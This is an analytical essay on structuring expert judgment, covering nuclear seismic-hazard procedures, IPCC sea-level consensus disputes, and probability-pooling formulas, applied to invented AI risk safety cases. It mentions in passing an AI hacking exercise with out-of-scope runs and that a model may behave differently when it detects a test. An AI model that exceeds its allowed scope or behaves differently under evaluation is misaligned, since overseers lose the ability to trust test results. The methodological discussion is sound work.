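Once the report is finished, the peer review panel states in a closure letter whether the study met the requirements and whether the evaluators adequately justified and documented their technical judgments. The reviewers don't have to agree with the model or its exact weights. A favorable letter doesn't bind the regulator, which can accept the study, accept it with exceptions or reject it.

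The procedure provides detailed safeguards for a minority view among proponents but does much less for a reviewer who disagrees with the rest of the review panel. NRC makes the panel's chair responsible for bringing the reviewers to a consensus view and combining their comments into one document.

Studies come in four levels, and all four need defined roles, evaluators, documentation and peer review from early on.

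| Level | Who does the work | Contact with outside experts | Peer reviewers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | About two evaluators | Little or none | About two |
| 2 | A small team | Individual calls, meetings or emails | Two or more |
| 3 | A team of five or more for each main subject | Workshops | About four to seven |
| 4 | 5 to 10 experts or 4 to 6 small teams for each main subject, each building a separate model | Workshops | About four to seven |

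At Level 4, a facilitator combines the separate models, often with equal weights. At Level 3, the team must agree on one model, although that model can contain many alternatives. The NRC has equal confidence in both levels, but organizers tend to choose Level 3 because it is less burdensome. Every US nuclear power plant now has a Level 3 study.

### Logic trees, and the trouble with very small weights

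Evaluators record the alternatives in a logic tree. Each uncertain question is a fork, each defensible answer is a branch, and the weights on the branches at a fork add up to one. The analyst multiplies the weights along a complete path to get that path's weight.

In an invented logic tree, the evaluators give a weight of 0.7 to the view that the nearest fault can produce at most a magnitude-6.5 earthquake, and 0.3 to the view that the maximum is 7.2. They give 0.6 to ground-motion model A and 0.4 to model B.

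| Largest earthquake | Ground-motion model | Weight | Yearly chance of exceeding the design level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6.5 | A | 0.42 | 10 in a million |
| 6.5 | B | 0.28 | 30 in a million |
| 7.2 | A | 0.18 | 40 in a million |
| 7.2 | B | 0.12 | 200 in a million |

The weighted mean is about 44 in a million. More than half of it comes from the last row, so a reader can see that the fault's maximum and model B deserve the closest attention.

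Now suppose someone on the team proposes model C, which implies a yearly chance of one in 100. The evaluators examine it and conclude that it is wrong, but give it a weight of 1% to avoid offending its author. The mean more than triples, to about 143 in a million, and 70% of it comes from a model that none of the evaluators believes.

NRC forbids giving token weights to interpretations that evaluators consider indefensible. Evaluators must remove these interpretations and write down why. NRC argues that token weights undermine the purpose of the study, needlessly complicate the calculation and can produce unintended results. Removal also seems fairer to model C's author, who can answer a written reason but can do very little about a weight of 1%.

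Evaluators can give a small weight to a view that is defensible but unlikely given the evidence. Readers can't tell from the weight alone whether the evaluators considered the view unlikely or indefensible, so the report needs to include their reasons for small weights as well as for exclusions.

Evaluators use judgment, not a formula, to decide whether a model is technically defensible. The model's proponent has to state its assumptions and limitations, show what supports it and answer technical challenges. The evaluators then assess the answers and, where possible, compare the model with observations. They can err by being too strict or too generous. NRC warns that experts tend to underestimate their uncertainty, and that published models may not cover every reasonable possibility. Evaluators sometimes have to build a model that nobody has proposed.

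No one can check the final range against the right answer either. NRC states that "there is no quantitative test" for whether a study has captured the center, body and range. Such a test would make the study unnecessary. Confidence has to come from how the evaluators worked and from the panel's endorsement.

That is much weaker than a measurement, and hazard estimates change. For 29 plant sites in the central and eastern United States, the typical yearly chance of shaking beyond the design level had been about 1 in 100,000. According to NRC's *Issue 199*, preliminary results from 2004 raised it to 6 or 7 in 100,000, mainly because of new ground-motion modelling. When NRC later assessed the risk to the plants, it ran the calculation with three sets of hazard estimates, including EPRI's from 1989 and Livermore's revised figures from 1994, so it was still using both of the studies that the committee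 had declined to choose between.

### A completed study at Yucca Mountain

In the 1990s DOE studied how likely a volcano was to break through the nuclear waste repository it planned to build at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. It finished the study in 1996, a year before the committee published its guidance, but NRC counts it among the studies that followed the more demanding SSHAC procedures.

Ten experts worked on it for about two and a half years. They studied data from the site and from similar volcanic areas, debated one another in workshops and on field trips, and each assessed where and when volcanoes might form over the next 10,000 years. NRC staff and people from federal, state and local oversight groups came to watch.

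The combined mean yearly chance was about 1.5 in 100 million, with 90% of the distribution between roughly 0.05 and 5 in 100 million. Under the rules that later governed the repository, DOE could ignore events with a yearly chance below 1 in 100 million. The range extended well above and below that limit, and DOE included volcanic eruptions in its safety assessment.

DOE repeated the study with new data and finished in 2008. The new mean was about 3 in 100 million, twice the old one but within the original range. This is reassuring about the procedure, but it is not an independent check because the two studies had methods and some people in common.

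### The dispute over PEGASOS

The sharpest criticism of the SSHAC procedure came from Switzerland. PEGASOS, a Level 4 study of the seismic hazard at the Swiss nuclear plants, ran from 2000 to 2004. Four teams assessed earthquake sources, five experts assessed ground motion, and a group of specialists assessed how local soil affects shaking. The study's hazard estimates were considerably higher than those from earlier Swiss studies, so the plant owners might have to pay for stronger protection.

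Klügel, who worked at one of the plants, criticized the method in *Problems in the application of the SSHAC probability method for assessing earthquake hazards at Swiss nuclear power plants* (2005). Klügel argued that combining experts' models with equal weights produced a political consensus, when the procedure should have determined which models the evidence supported. In Klügel's view, each expert added uncertainty and the procedure had no strong way to remove it, so the final hazard estimate was too high. Klügel also argued that the results did not fit Switzerland's earthquake record.

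Three members of the original committee, Budnitz, Cornell and Morris, replied in the same journal that Klügel had misunderstood the method. It is meant to represent what specialists know and how uncertain they are, and it doesn't require them to agree. On this view, a wide distribution isn't a sign of failure if knowledge really is poor.

The reply seems right about consensus, but it doesn't fully answer the complaint about evidence. A procedure that admits views more easily than it removes them will produce wide ranges whether or not knowledge is poor, and a reader of the final distribution can't tell whether the width reflects poor knowledge or the procedure. The danger is probably greatest at Level 4, where each expert builds a separate model and the facilitator often gives all the models equal weight, whereas a Level 3 team has to argue over every branch of one shared tree. Requiring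 written reasons for each exclusion and each weight also helps, because a critic can then challenge a particular decision.

The historical record gives Klügel's case only limited support. It can show that a model predicts moderate shaking too often, but it is weak evidence about shaking with a yearly chance of one in 10,000, since 300 years of records at a site would have only a 3% chance of including it. Bommer and Abrahamson (2006) had another explanation for why new hazard estimates often exceed old ones: many older studies had not properly allowed for the random variation in shaking between similar earthquakes. If so, a jump in the estimate can mean that the earlier study was wrong.

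Klügel's employer would benefit from a lower estimate. That is a reason to check the argument carefully, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong. The same applies when an AI company disputes a high estimate of the risk from its own model.

### What would take the place of earthquake records

AI researchers lack the kind of evidence that limits disagreement among seismologists. Livermore's experts had 30 to 40 years of instrument readings and about 300 years of historical earthquakes. They could also use the Gutenberg-Richter relationship to estimate the frequency of rare large earthquakes from common small ones. Even so, a badly designed question contributed to a mean estimate that Livermore later judged to be 5 to 30 times too high.

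No known law relates the frequency of small AI incidents to the frequency of catastrophes. Nobody can calculate from the 9 out-of-scope runs in AISI's hacking exercise how often a model would do something a thousand times worse. The AI record also goes out of date faster than the seismic one, because a company may replace its best model within months, while a fault behaves much the same from one century to the next. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test.

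Waiting for events to settle the question would take too long. The two invented experts put the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack at 1% and 12%. A year with no attack would favor the 1% estimate by a ratio of only 1.125 to 1. It would take about 20 such years, with the model and its users unchanged, for the ratio to reach 10 to 1.

So the evaluators would have to test the reasoning where some evidence exists. They could ask the third expert which step of an attack the model makes easier, which test results show this, and what the same reasoning would have predicted about last year's models. If it would have predicted that novices using those models could complete laboratory procedures that they in fact failed, the expert would need to explain the discrepancy. The first expert should face the same questions, since a low estimate can be just as indefensible as a high one.

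The two experts' views about the planned laboratory trial already give the evaluators a simple logic tree, which branches on whether novices using the model can complete the procedure. If they can, the first expert's estimate is 5.5% and the third's is 14%. If they can't, the estimates are 0.5% and 4%. If the evaluators find both experts' reasoning defensible, weight it equally, and give the novices a 40% chance of success, the mean is about 5.3%. More usefully, the board can see that the estimates range from 0.5% to 14% and that the trial would settle which half of the tree applies.

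This procedure works best for narrow questions, such as how to treat the response of the employee in Anthropic's February survey who never directly answered the key question. Evaluators would have had to give a written reason for setting that response aside.

The procedure would help much less with the broad dispute between the skeptics and the concerned group in the Forecasting Research Institute's experiment. Neither group had shown the other to be unreasonable, so an honest evaluator would probably have to keep both views. The resulting range would run from about 0.1% to 20%, even using only the group medians. That range may accurately describe what people know about the risk from AI this century, but it gives a board little help in deciding whether to release a particular model.

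### Who could act as evaluator

A company's own staff know the most about its models, but their jobs and shares depend on releasing them. Outside researchers have fewer financial ties, but many have argued in public for years that the risk is high or that it is low. Seismology is also a small field where most specialists know each other. The SSHAC rules allow evaluators to have past ties or public positions, but require them to declare conflicts of interest and stop acting as advocates. The rules also recommend a team that no single organization dominates.

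By those standards, Anthropic's staff would be well suited to be resource experts and proponents, and they could supply some but not all of the evaluators. AISI has tested models itself, so it could present data as a resource expert. METR has done several of these jobs at once. It ran its own tests of Opus 4.6, argued that research could speed up a great deal without full automation, and reviewed Anthropic's conclusion. Each job was useful, but nobody on the panel that signs the closure letter should also be defending an interpretation.

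Neutral evaluators would be less useful if no one could act on their findings. A nuclear plant's owner pays for its hazard study, as an AI company would, but the NRC can reject the study. In most countries no regulator has comparable power over an AI company's safety case, so the company could receive an unfavorable closure letter and release the model anyway. Publishing the letter would at least let outsiders see that the company had done this.

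### Whether it is fast enough

A full study would clearly take too long to carry out for each new AI model. Anthropic published system cards for new models in February, April, June and September 2026. If a panel had started two years before the February release and worked as long as the ten volcano experts did, it would still have been deliberating when the June model came out.

DOE went faster in the late 1990s, when it commissioned five more expert studies for Yucca Mountain, on subjects such as how quickly the waste containers would corrode. NRC reports that each took about a year. DOE used panels of only four or five people, contracted them to a fixed schedule, and limited the questions to those its safety assessment needed. A year is still too long for a study of an AI model.

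A more promising idea is for seismologists to build a regional model once and then adapt it to each plant with a smaller study. For the central and eastern United States, they used Level 3 to build a model of earthquake sources that many plants could share. They compared it with earlier models at seven test sites, according to PreventionWeb's *New seismic model will refine hazard analysis at US nuclear plants*. When EPRI updated the ground-motion models for the region, it chose Level 2 with some Level 3 activities added. Part of the work was telephoning outside specialists, and EPRI printed a record of each call with the expert's name, the date, the questions and the answers.

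AI companies could share the slow part in the same way. One thorough study, renewed every year or so, could cover who might attempt a biological attack, what usually stops them, and how much a model's help would matter. For each release, a small team would add that model's test results and safeguards. However, a new model might be able to do something that the shared study did not cover. The NRC's rule for old hazard studies would help with this. Before an old study is relied on, a small team carries out a Level 1 study with the latest information and compares the results, and it may conclude that the old study should be revised or replaced.

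Level 1 is probably feasible for every major release, since it needs only about two evaluators and two peer reviewers. Its most useful requirement is that the reviewers start before the work is finished. METR criticized the answer options in Anthropic's February survey only after the staff had filled it in. A reviewer who saw the survey beforehand could have asked for another answer option.

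## Choosing between a consensus, an aggregate and the full range of views

Evaluators can remove the views that fail technical challenge, but several may remain and point to different decisions. The people writing the safety case then have to choose what to show the board. Climate scientists have probably had the most public argument about this choice. Much of it was about how far the sea will rise by 2100, and at different times they have tried a consensus, a combined figure and a reported range.

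### Consensus, and the ice sheets that the IPCC could not agree on

A board can act on a consensus without settling a technical dispute, and a company that dislikes the conclusion can't quote one expert against another. A consensus can also have a large influence on policy. In its first report in 1990, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, agreed that the world was likely to warm faster than at any time in the past 10,000 years. In *The Limits of Consensus*, Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007) credit that conclusion with helping to start the negotiations on the UN climate treaty, although their article is mainly a criticism of the panel's emphasis on consensus.

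Their main example is the panel's treatment of ice sheets. In its fourth assessment, the IPCC (2007) projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 cm over roughly a century, depending on emissions. Some glaciers in Greenland and West Antarctica had recently begun to flow faster into the sea, and the models of the time could not predict what they would do next. The chapter's authors worked out three possibilities:

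- The extra ice loss continues at its recent rate, adding about 3.5 cm over the century.
- It fades away, which lowers the projections by 2 cm.
- It grows as the world warms, which adds 10 to 20 cm to the upper bounds.

They wrote that they could not assess how likely any of these was, and that nobody could yet give a best estimate. But the range of 18 to 59 cm assumed that the loss would continue at its recent rate. If they had assumed it would grow with temperature, the top of the range would have been about 76 cm.

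The range appeared in a table in the IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers*, which far more people read than the chapter. The accompanying text said that larger values "cannot be excluded" and that the authors could not give an upper bound.

Oppenheimer and colleagues objected that the table gave the opposite impression. The previous assessment, in 2001, had given a range of up to 88 cm, so a reader comparing the two would conclude that scientists had become more confident, just when new observations had shown that their ice models were inadequate. The IPCC explained in the chapter that the range had narrowed because of how it treated the uncertainties. Grist's *Climate change*, which reprinted much of the article, includes another complaint. The 2001 summary had given a figure for West Antarctica for the centuries after 2100, but the 2007 summary didn't mention it. West Antarctica holds enough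 ice to raise the sea by about 5 meters. The critics presumed that the panel had failed to agree, and pointed out that it could have asked experts for their own estimates.

Solomon and other IPCC authors replied in *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008) that the criticism was misleading, pointing to the qualifications in the summary's text. As Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues answered in *Response* (2008), readers notice the numbers in a prominent table and often ignore the words around them, and people were already citing 59 cm as the maximum.

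Later projections mostly support the critics. By 2013 the IPCC projected 52 to 98 cm of sea-level rise for a high-emissions future, and that range still left out a possible collapse of parts of the Antarctic ice sheet (Lipscomb, Behar and Morrison, *Sea-level projections, adaptation planning, and actionable science*, 2025). Anthropic's "0 of 16" survey result was similarly easy to quote without its qualifications.

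A group doesn't have to err on the reassuring side, but there is some reason to expect it. O’Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer (2012), in *The rapid disintegration of projections*, found that new information was only part of the reason why the IPCC's authors gave up on projecting West Antarctica. It also mattered how the panel had chosen people for its writing groups and how those groups worked. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2012) argue that scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama" because their profession values restraint. (Oppenheimer and Oreskes worked on several of these papers, so they aren't fully independent of one another.)

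Earlier assessments of the ozone layer followed a similar course. Most researchers had discounted certain chemical reactions, and nearly all the models left them out. The assessments played down some scientists' concerns until 1985, when researchers reported the hole over Antarctica.

People can also join a consensus without believing it. Beatty and Moore (2010), in *Should We Aim for Consensus?*, treat agreeing to a group statement as deciding to let it stand as the group's position. A member may agree to that while privately thinking the statement is wrong, perhaps because the others listened properly and the group has to say something. Five signatures therefore don't show that five people reached the same conclusion. *Scientific consensus-seeking*, a chapter on the IPCC, cites Beatty and Moore for the criticism that consensus can hide legitimate disagreement.

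Beatty and Moore think groups can still issue joint positions. They think outsiders have more reason to trust such a position when they can see that a minority still disagrees but accepts that it had a fair hearing. If the three invented experts settle on 3%, the safety case should therefore state whether the third expert now believes 3% or has only agreed not to block it.

Experts can agree on a sentence because each understands it differently. In a 2014 talk, *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, Morgan describes how members of a committee of science advisers to the US Environmental Protection Agency put numbers on the word "likely". The lowest probability that the word could cover differed between members by four orders of magnitude. Members of a panel that unanimously calls a risk "very low" may likewise have very different probabilities in mind.

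A consensus works for claims on which the experts' private numerical estimates already lead to the same decision. The report should show anything the group could not agree on as prominently as the agreed figure. In 2007, for example, the IPCC could have added a row for rapid ice loss to its table, with "no agreed estimate" in place of a number.

### One combined figure

Resources for the Future's *The Cooke Method* (2010) summarizes the risk consultant Aspinall's advice to quantify the uncertainty in complex situations rather than force a consensus, which can be counterproductive. An aggregate does this and gives the board a figure to compare with its 4% limit, even when the experts won't agree on one.

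Sometimes an analyst needs an aggregate of the experts' answers. *Direct Incorporation of Expert Opinion into Parametric Survival Models*, a paper on forecasting patients' survival, explains that these answers are often inputs to a larger model with many other uncertain inputs. Running the larger model separately for every expert and every other assumption may produce too many scenarios to compute or read.

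In *When Is It Appropriate to Combine Expert Judgments?*, Keith (1996) argued that combining judgments is seldom appropriate when experts hold different causal models. The share of experts who hold a view is not the probability that the view is right, because experts learn from the same teachers and read the same papers, and someone chose who would be on the panel. Suppose the company invites two more experts who share the first one's outlook and also say 1%. The mean drops from 5% to 3.4%, which is under the limit, even though nobody has learned anything about the AI model.

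Morgan agrees that displaying the range is generally better, and adds that if the experts understand the science very differently, the combined distribution "may not adequately represent anyone's judgment". Morgan is firmest about non-linear calculations, in which the output doesn't change in proportion to the input. For example, combining views could go wrong if one expert thinks that many people will attempt an attack with a model's help but that it will hardly help them, while another thinks that very few will try but that the help would be substantial.

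| | Attempts a year | Chance that each succeeds | Expected successful attacks a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert who fears many weak attempts | 10 | 0.1% | 0.01 |
| Expert who fears a few strong ones | 0.1 | 10% | 0.01 |
| Average of their inputs | 5.05 | 5.05% | 0.26 |

The two experts agree exactly on the risk, but the averaged inputs give a figure about 25 times higher. An analyst can avoid this error by calculating a result from each expert's own inputs and then averaging only the results. Morgan's rule is therefore stricter than necessary if the board only wants an expected value. But Keith's objection also applies to the average of the results.

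Keith instead proposes working through the decision separately under each expert's judgment. The board can ignore the disagreement if every expert's numbers lead to the same choice, but it needs to know if they lead to different ones. *Four Common Simplifications of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis do not hold*, a study of river restoration, recommends the same approach for experts from different schools of thought.

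Defenders of aggregation can reply that the board will weight the views whether or not anyone writes the weights down. The first two invented experts average 1.5% and the third says 12%. If the board compares the expected risk with its limit and releases the model, it is acting as if the third expert deserves less than about 24% of the weight. Writing the weight down lets other people challenge it. This reply seems right, but it supports having the accountable people choose the weights openly, not having an analyst choose them earlier by taking a mean and passing on only the result.

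Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke (2016), in *A commentary on “how to interpret expert judgment assessments”*, defend weighting ice-sheet experts by how well each one assessed uncertainty on questions whose answers the analysts already knew, rather than counting how many experts hold each view. For AI, it is difficult to find such questions that resemble the real one closely enough. If the experts form two schools of thought whose ranges don't overlap, Bamber and colleagues would normally go back to the experts before combining their judgments, because the question or the experts' knowledge may be ambiguous in a way that can't be seen in the numbers.

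An aggregate is easiest to defend when the experts share a causal model and differ only about the values to put into it, and hardest to defend when no panel member's view is close to the average.

### The full range

Stirling's *Keep it complex* (2010) argues for "plural and conditional" advice, which presents each reasonable interpretation of the evidence and ties it to the assumptions and values behind it.

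Stirling's best evidence comes from 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of different ways of producing energy. Many gave tiny uncertainty ranges or none, so each looked conclusive on its own. But their results differed by many orders of magnitude, and a government could have used them to support almost any ranking of the technologies. A minister who received only one of the studies could not have known this.

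Stirling points to the Bank of England's interest-rate committee as a working model. Its reports give members' contrasting recommendations and the reasons for them. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because the committee's members vote, which produces a single interest rate at each meeting however much they disagree. Experts who advise an AI company don't usually get a vote, so someone else has to turn their views into a decision.

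Many officials think such advice is useless to them. When Stirling and colleagues mapped the views of leading advisers on genetically modified crops, civil servants told Stirling that the results would be "absolutely no use" in making policy. The responsible minister, Mo Mowlam, later saw the results and liked having the alternatives laid out. One minister's reaction is weak evidence, but it suggests that authors should ask decision-makers whether they want a single answer instead of assuming that they do.

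A more serious worry is that readers will pick the view that suits them. *Seeing What You Want to See* (Dieckmann, Gregory and colleagues, 2017) reports two studies in which people's motives and worldviews affected which values in a numerical range they thought more likely. The effect weakened when the researchers made the correct interpretation clear. An executive who wants to release a model could similarly read "1% to 12%" and conclude that 1% is most likely.

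Stirling replies that single answers are even easier to manipulate, because the political pressure takes effect before anyone outside sees the advice. With a range of views, the executive at least has to choose where others can see. This is an advantage only if someone asks the executive for reasons. Stirling also concedes that plural advice is "not a panacea" and can't remove the effects of power or group dynamics.

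Lipscomb and colleagues describe a different kind of failure. In 2016 DeConto and Pollard published a model in which warming broke up Antarctica's floating ice shelves and the tall ice cliffs behind them then collapsed. This alone could raise the sea by more than a meter before 2100. Nobody had seen this happen to a present-day Antarctic ice shelf, but journalists covered the model widely and planners soon adopted figures that drew on it. California's high-end projection of sea-level rise for 2100 went from 1.4 m in 2013 to 3.1 m in 2018, then down to 2.0 m in 2024. By then other researchers had challenged the model's assumptions, and DeConto, Pollard and colleagues had lowered their own estimate of Antarctica's contribution this century to half a meter or less.

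Lipscomb and colleagues conclude that planners should act on a claim only when a diverse group of experts, working openly, has found several independent lines of good evidence for it. They would still use weaker claims to test whether a plan could cope with a surprise. For instance, engineers might build a levee for a 1 m rise in water level and leave room to strengthen it.

This is sensible for levees, which engineers can raise later. It works less well for AI. Few warnings about an unprecedented catastrophe could meet that standard, and a company that publishes a model's weights can't take them back. Such a rule would put the burden of proof on whoever thinks the release is dangerous, but a safety case is supposed to put it on the developer.

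California's problem came from how it used the high-end figure, not from reporting a wide range. The 2018 guidance told planners to apply that disputed figure to anything whose failure would considerably affect public health, public safety or the environment, which made it a building requirement. New Zealand's officials based their main recommendations on better-supported science, made limited use of the more speculative projections in stress tests, and never had to reverse themselves.

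The IPCC has since moved in the same direction. RealClimate (2021) reports that the panel's 2021 assessment drew on an expert survey and a more detailed elicitation, and that it described rapid ice loss as a "low-likelihood, high-impact storyline" that could add more than a meter to sea level by 2100. The panel also published two sets of projections. Under very high emissions, the upper bound for sea-level rise by 2100 was 1.6 m when the panel counted only processes that scientists understand reasonably well, and 2.4 m when it included poorly understood ones. It gave no probability for the poorly understood processes. A planner could see both figures and tell them apart, whereas in 2007 the same information would have been scattered across a table, a paragraph and a chapter.

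A range is useful to a board when each view comes with its reasons and its consequence for the decision. For example, "under 4% if a lack of hands-on laboratory skill is what stops attackers, and over 4% if poor planning is" is more helpful than "between 1% and 12%" because it shows the board what it has to decide or find out.

### Whether admitting disagreement costs trust

Authors sometimes hide disagreement because they expect that admitting it would make readers lose confidence in them. Researchers have tested this, mostly on members of the public, and found that the effect on confidence depends a good deal on what the authors admit.

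Giving a numerical range seems to do little harm to readers' trust. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments, including one on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. Participants read facts about subjects such as unemployment and immigration, with or without a statement of uncertainty. Those who were given the statement noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words.

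Reporting a range can even increase trust. In *Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists' predictions* (2019), Howe, MacInnis and colleagues showed 1,174 American adults predictions of sea-level rise. Adding a best case and a worst case to the most likely figure raised the share of people with high trust in scientists by about 8 percentage points. Adding only a worst case did not raise trust. The gain also disappeared when participants also read that storm surges made the full effects impossible to predict.

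*A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) found that news of scientists disagreeing tended to have negative effects on audiences, while numerical ranges and probabilities had positive effects or none. *Conflict Aversion* (Smithson, 1999) found that people preferred two sources who agreed on something vague to two who contradicted each other, even when the information was equivalent. They also thought the contradictory pair less credible. This gives a company an incentive to have its experts agree on a vague phrase.

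But hiding the uncertainty can damage trust more than disclosing it would if conflicting information emerges later. For *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (2022), Batteux and colleagues showed 328 British adults either a confident or an uncertain government announcement about COVID-19 vaccines, then gave everyone conflicting information about the vaccines' effectiveness. Trust fell further among those who had seen the confident version, by about a third of a standard deviation (d = 0.34). The difference for willingness to be vaccinated was the same size. An AI company whose model has thousands of outside testers should expect conflicting information to emerge.

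For a safety case, it matters more whether disclosure improves decisions. *Uncertainty forecasts improve weather-related decisions and attenuate the effects of forecast error* (Joslyn and LeClerc, 2012) reports experiments in which people acted as road managers and decided each night whether to pay for salt. Participants who saw the probability of freezing made better decisions than those who saw only a temperature, and trusted the forecast more. Those who received both the probability and a recommendation did best. These results give some support for presenting a board with both the spread of views and advice on what to do.

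All this evidence is indirect. The road managers got feedback every night, which a board deciding about catastrophic risk will never get. None of these experiments tested directors or regulators reading a safety case.

### How the International AI Safety Report handles disagreement

The *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, is the closest thing AI has to an IPCC assessment. More than 100 experts contributed to its second edition, published in February 2026, and about 30 countries nominated members of its advisory panel. The writers had full discretion over the content.

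The International AI Safety Report states a shared position where its contributors have one, mostly about the present. For example, they agreed that the AI systems of the time lacked the abilities needed to escape human control. Where opinions about the future differ, the report describes the difference in words. It says economists disagree about how far automation will reduce employment, with some expecting new jobs to offset the losses and others expecting lasting damage to jobs and wages. The first edition, from January 2025, says some experts found a loss of control within several years implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention.

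This avoids the mistake of 2007, because readers of the summary can see that experts disagree about the worst outcomes. It also lets people who disagree strongly sign the same document, since they only have to agree on how to describe the dispute. But the writers generally don't say how many contributors hold each view, who they are or what probabilities they give. "Some experts" could be three people or half the field, and "likely" could mean almost any probability, as Morgan's example shows.

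The Report's style of description is probably enough for governments that want an overview of the science, but a board with a 4% limit needs numbers. A safety case could keep that style and add each expert's estimate, the reasoning behind it and, if the expert agrees, their name.

### Matching the report to the disagreement

Whether to report a consensus, an aggregate or the full range of views depends mainly on why the experts disagree. A safety case makes many claims, so its authors should choose separately for each one.

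| What divides the experts | What to report | What to put next to it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing that would change the decision | A consensus, in numbers | Any remaining objection, and whether each expert believes the figure or only accepts it |
| They read the question differently | Nothing yet: reword the question and ask everyone again | The old and new answers |
| They have seen different evidence | Nothing yet: share the evidence and ask again. If that is impossible, the full range | Which evidence each expert saw |
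| They share a causal model but put different values into it | An aggregate | The individual estimates and the method of combining them |
| They hold different causal models | The full range, with an estimate for each model | The decision that follows from each, and what evidence would tell them apart |
| They agree on the risk but not on whether it is acceptable | A consensus or aggregate for the risk | Each expert's view of the limit, for the board to consider |
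| One view has failed technical challenge | The remaining views, in whichever form suits them | The rejected view and the written reason for rejecting it |

An invented safety case shows how a consensus, an aggregate and the full range of views can be used together. A company wants to release a model that can plan laboratory work. The company's limit is still a 4% yearly chance that the model gives decisive help in a mass-casualty attack. It asks five experts three questions.

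The company first asks how likely the model is to give such help while its safeguards are working. All five privately answer less than 0.1% a year, so it reports that as a consensus.

Next, the company asks how likely attackers are to get past the safeguards within a year. The experts all reason from the record of earlier models and answer 11%, 13%, 15%, 17% and 19%. The company reports the mean, 15%, and lists the five answers.

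Finally, the company asks how likely an attack would be if the safeguards failed. Three experts think hands-on laboratory skill is the main obstacle for attackers, and estimate 4%. The other two think the main obstacle is planning and troubleshooting, which the model does well, and estimate 40%. The company reports both views with their reasons.

Excluding the small risk while the safeguards hold, the total risk is 0.6% (15% of 4%) on the majority's view and 6% (15% of 40%) on the minority's. Averaging the answers about the safeguards did no harm, because any figure from 11% to 19% would have kept the majority's total under the limit and the minority's above it.

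Averaging the experts' answers about an attack would have badly misled the board. The mean answer is 18.4%, which gives a total risk of about 2.8%. The board would have seen a figure safely under its limit and released the model, without learning that two of its five experts put the risk at 6%. If the board sees both views, it can tell that its decision depends on what stops attackers, and can hold the release until the company has run its laboratory trial with novices.

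## Combining experts' numbers, and what an average hides

In the last example, averaging misled the board because the experts disagreed about what stops attackers. Authors with good reason to report a single figure must still choose a formula for combining the experts' estimates, and that choice alone can determine whether a system passes.

Suppose five experts estimate the chance that a new model, with its safeguards in place, enables a serious attack within a year. They answer 0.01%, 0.02%, 0.05%, 0.1% and 5%. The company will tolerate at most 0.2%. (These numbers are invented too.)

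| Formula | Combined estimate | Within the 0.2% limit? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear pool (the mean) | 1.04% | No |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.09% | Yes |
| Median | 0.05% | Yes |

### What each formula assumes

The linear pool is a weighted arithmetic mean. If the experts' probabilities are p₁ to pₙ, and their weights w₁ to wₙ add up to one, the combined probability is

P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

With equal weights, the fifth expert accounts for 1 percentage point of the 1.04% average. One ground-motion expert similarly dominated Livermore's mean earthquake estimates.

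This formula makes sense if exactly one expert has the right figure and each expert's weight is the chance that they are the one. Equal weights then imply a 20% chance that the true figure is 5%. Anyone who believes that should accept the 1.04%. But authors often choose equal weights because they don't want to rank their experts, so the 20% may not be anyone's opinion.

The logarithmic pool uses the weighted geometric mean. The analyst calculates one such mean for the attack happening and another for it not happening, then rescales them so that they add up to one:

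G = p₁^w₁ × p₂^w₂ × … × pₙ^wₙ

H = (1 − p₁)^w₁ × (1 − p₂)^w₂ × … × (1 − pₙ)^wₙ

P = G / (G + H)

Here G is 0.087% and H is 98.9%, so P is about 0.088%. This formula depends on the ratio between estimates. The fifth expert would have to say 76% before the logarithmic pool went over the 0.2% limit, whereas anything above 0.82% would push the mean over it. Very low estimates have much more influence. If the first expert said one in a million instead of one in 10,000, the mean would barely move, but the pool would fall to 0.035%. If any expert said zero, the pool would be zero.

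An advantage of the logarithmic pool is that it gives the same result whether the experts update on shared evidence before or after the analyst combines their answers. Suppose a laboratory trial gives everyone reason to multiply their odds of an attack by ten. The logarithmic pool gives 0.87% in either order. The linear pool gives 7.3% if the experts update first and 9.5% if the analyst averages first.

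The median is the middle estimate when the analyst puts them in order, and it does not depend on how far the others are from it. The fifth expert could say 0.06% or 100%, and the median would still be 0.05%. This protects the result from a typing error or an overconfident expert, but it also discards the warning if the fifth expert has noticed something the other four missed.

Research on which formula works best is mixed. The NRC's *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities* (NUREG-2255, 2024) summarizes much of it. Hora found that geometric combination does best when experts are independent and well calibrated, and does less well relative to the simple average as they become more dependent or less calibrated. Clemen and Winkler concluded from a review of the evidence that simple averages tend to do quite well. But when Hammitt and Zhang simulated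 pairs of well-calibrated experts, equal weighting did worse than the four alternatives they tried.

Experts on AI risk are probably far from independent, since they read the same system cards and know about the same incidents, and nobody has shown that they are well calibrated on rare catastrophes. Given Hora's results, these are reasons to prefer the mean to the logarithmic pool, but they don't justify much confidence in the mean.

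### Mean or percentile: the dispute in seismic hazard

Seismologists have argued about a similar choice since 2005. A logic tree gives them many hazard estimates, each with a weight, but an engineer often needs just one.

In *The Case for Using Mean Seismic Hazard*, McGuire, Cornell and Toro (2005) argued that anyone who needs a single figure should always use the mean. They said this fits modern interpretations of probability and existing practice in safety goals and cost-benefit analysis. Musson (2005) agreed in *Against fractiles* (fractiles are percentiles). Abrahamson and Bommer (2005) instead described the hazard by its percentiles, which let a designer choose how confident to be. At the 85th percentile, for example, 85% of the weight is on estimates at or below the chosen figure.

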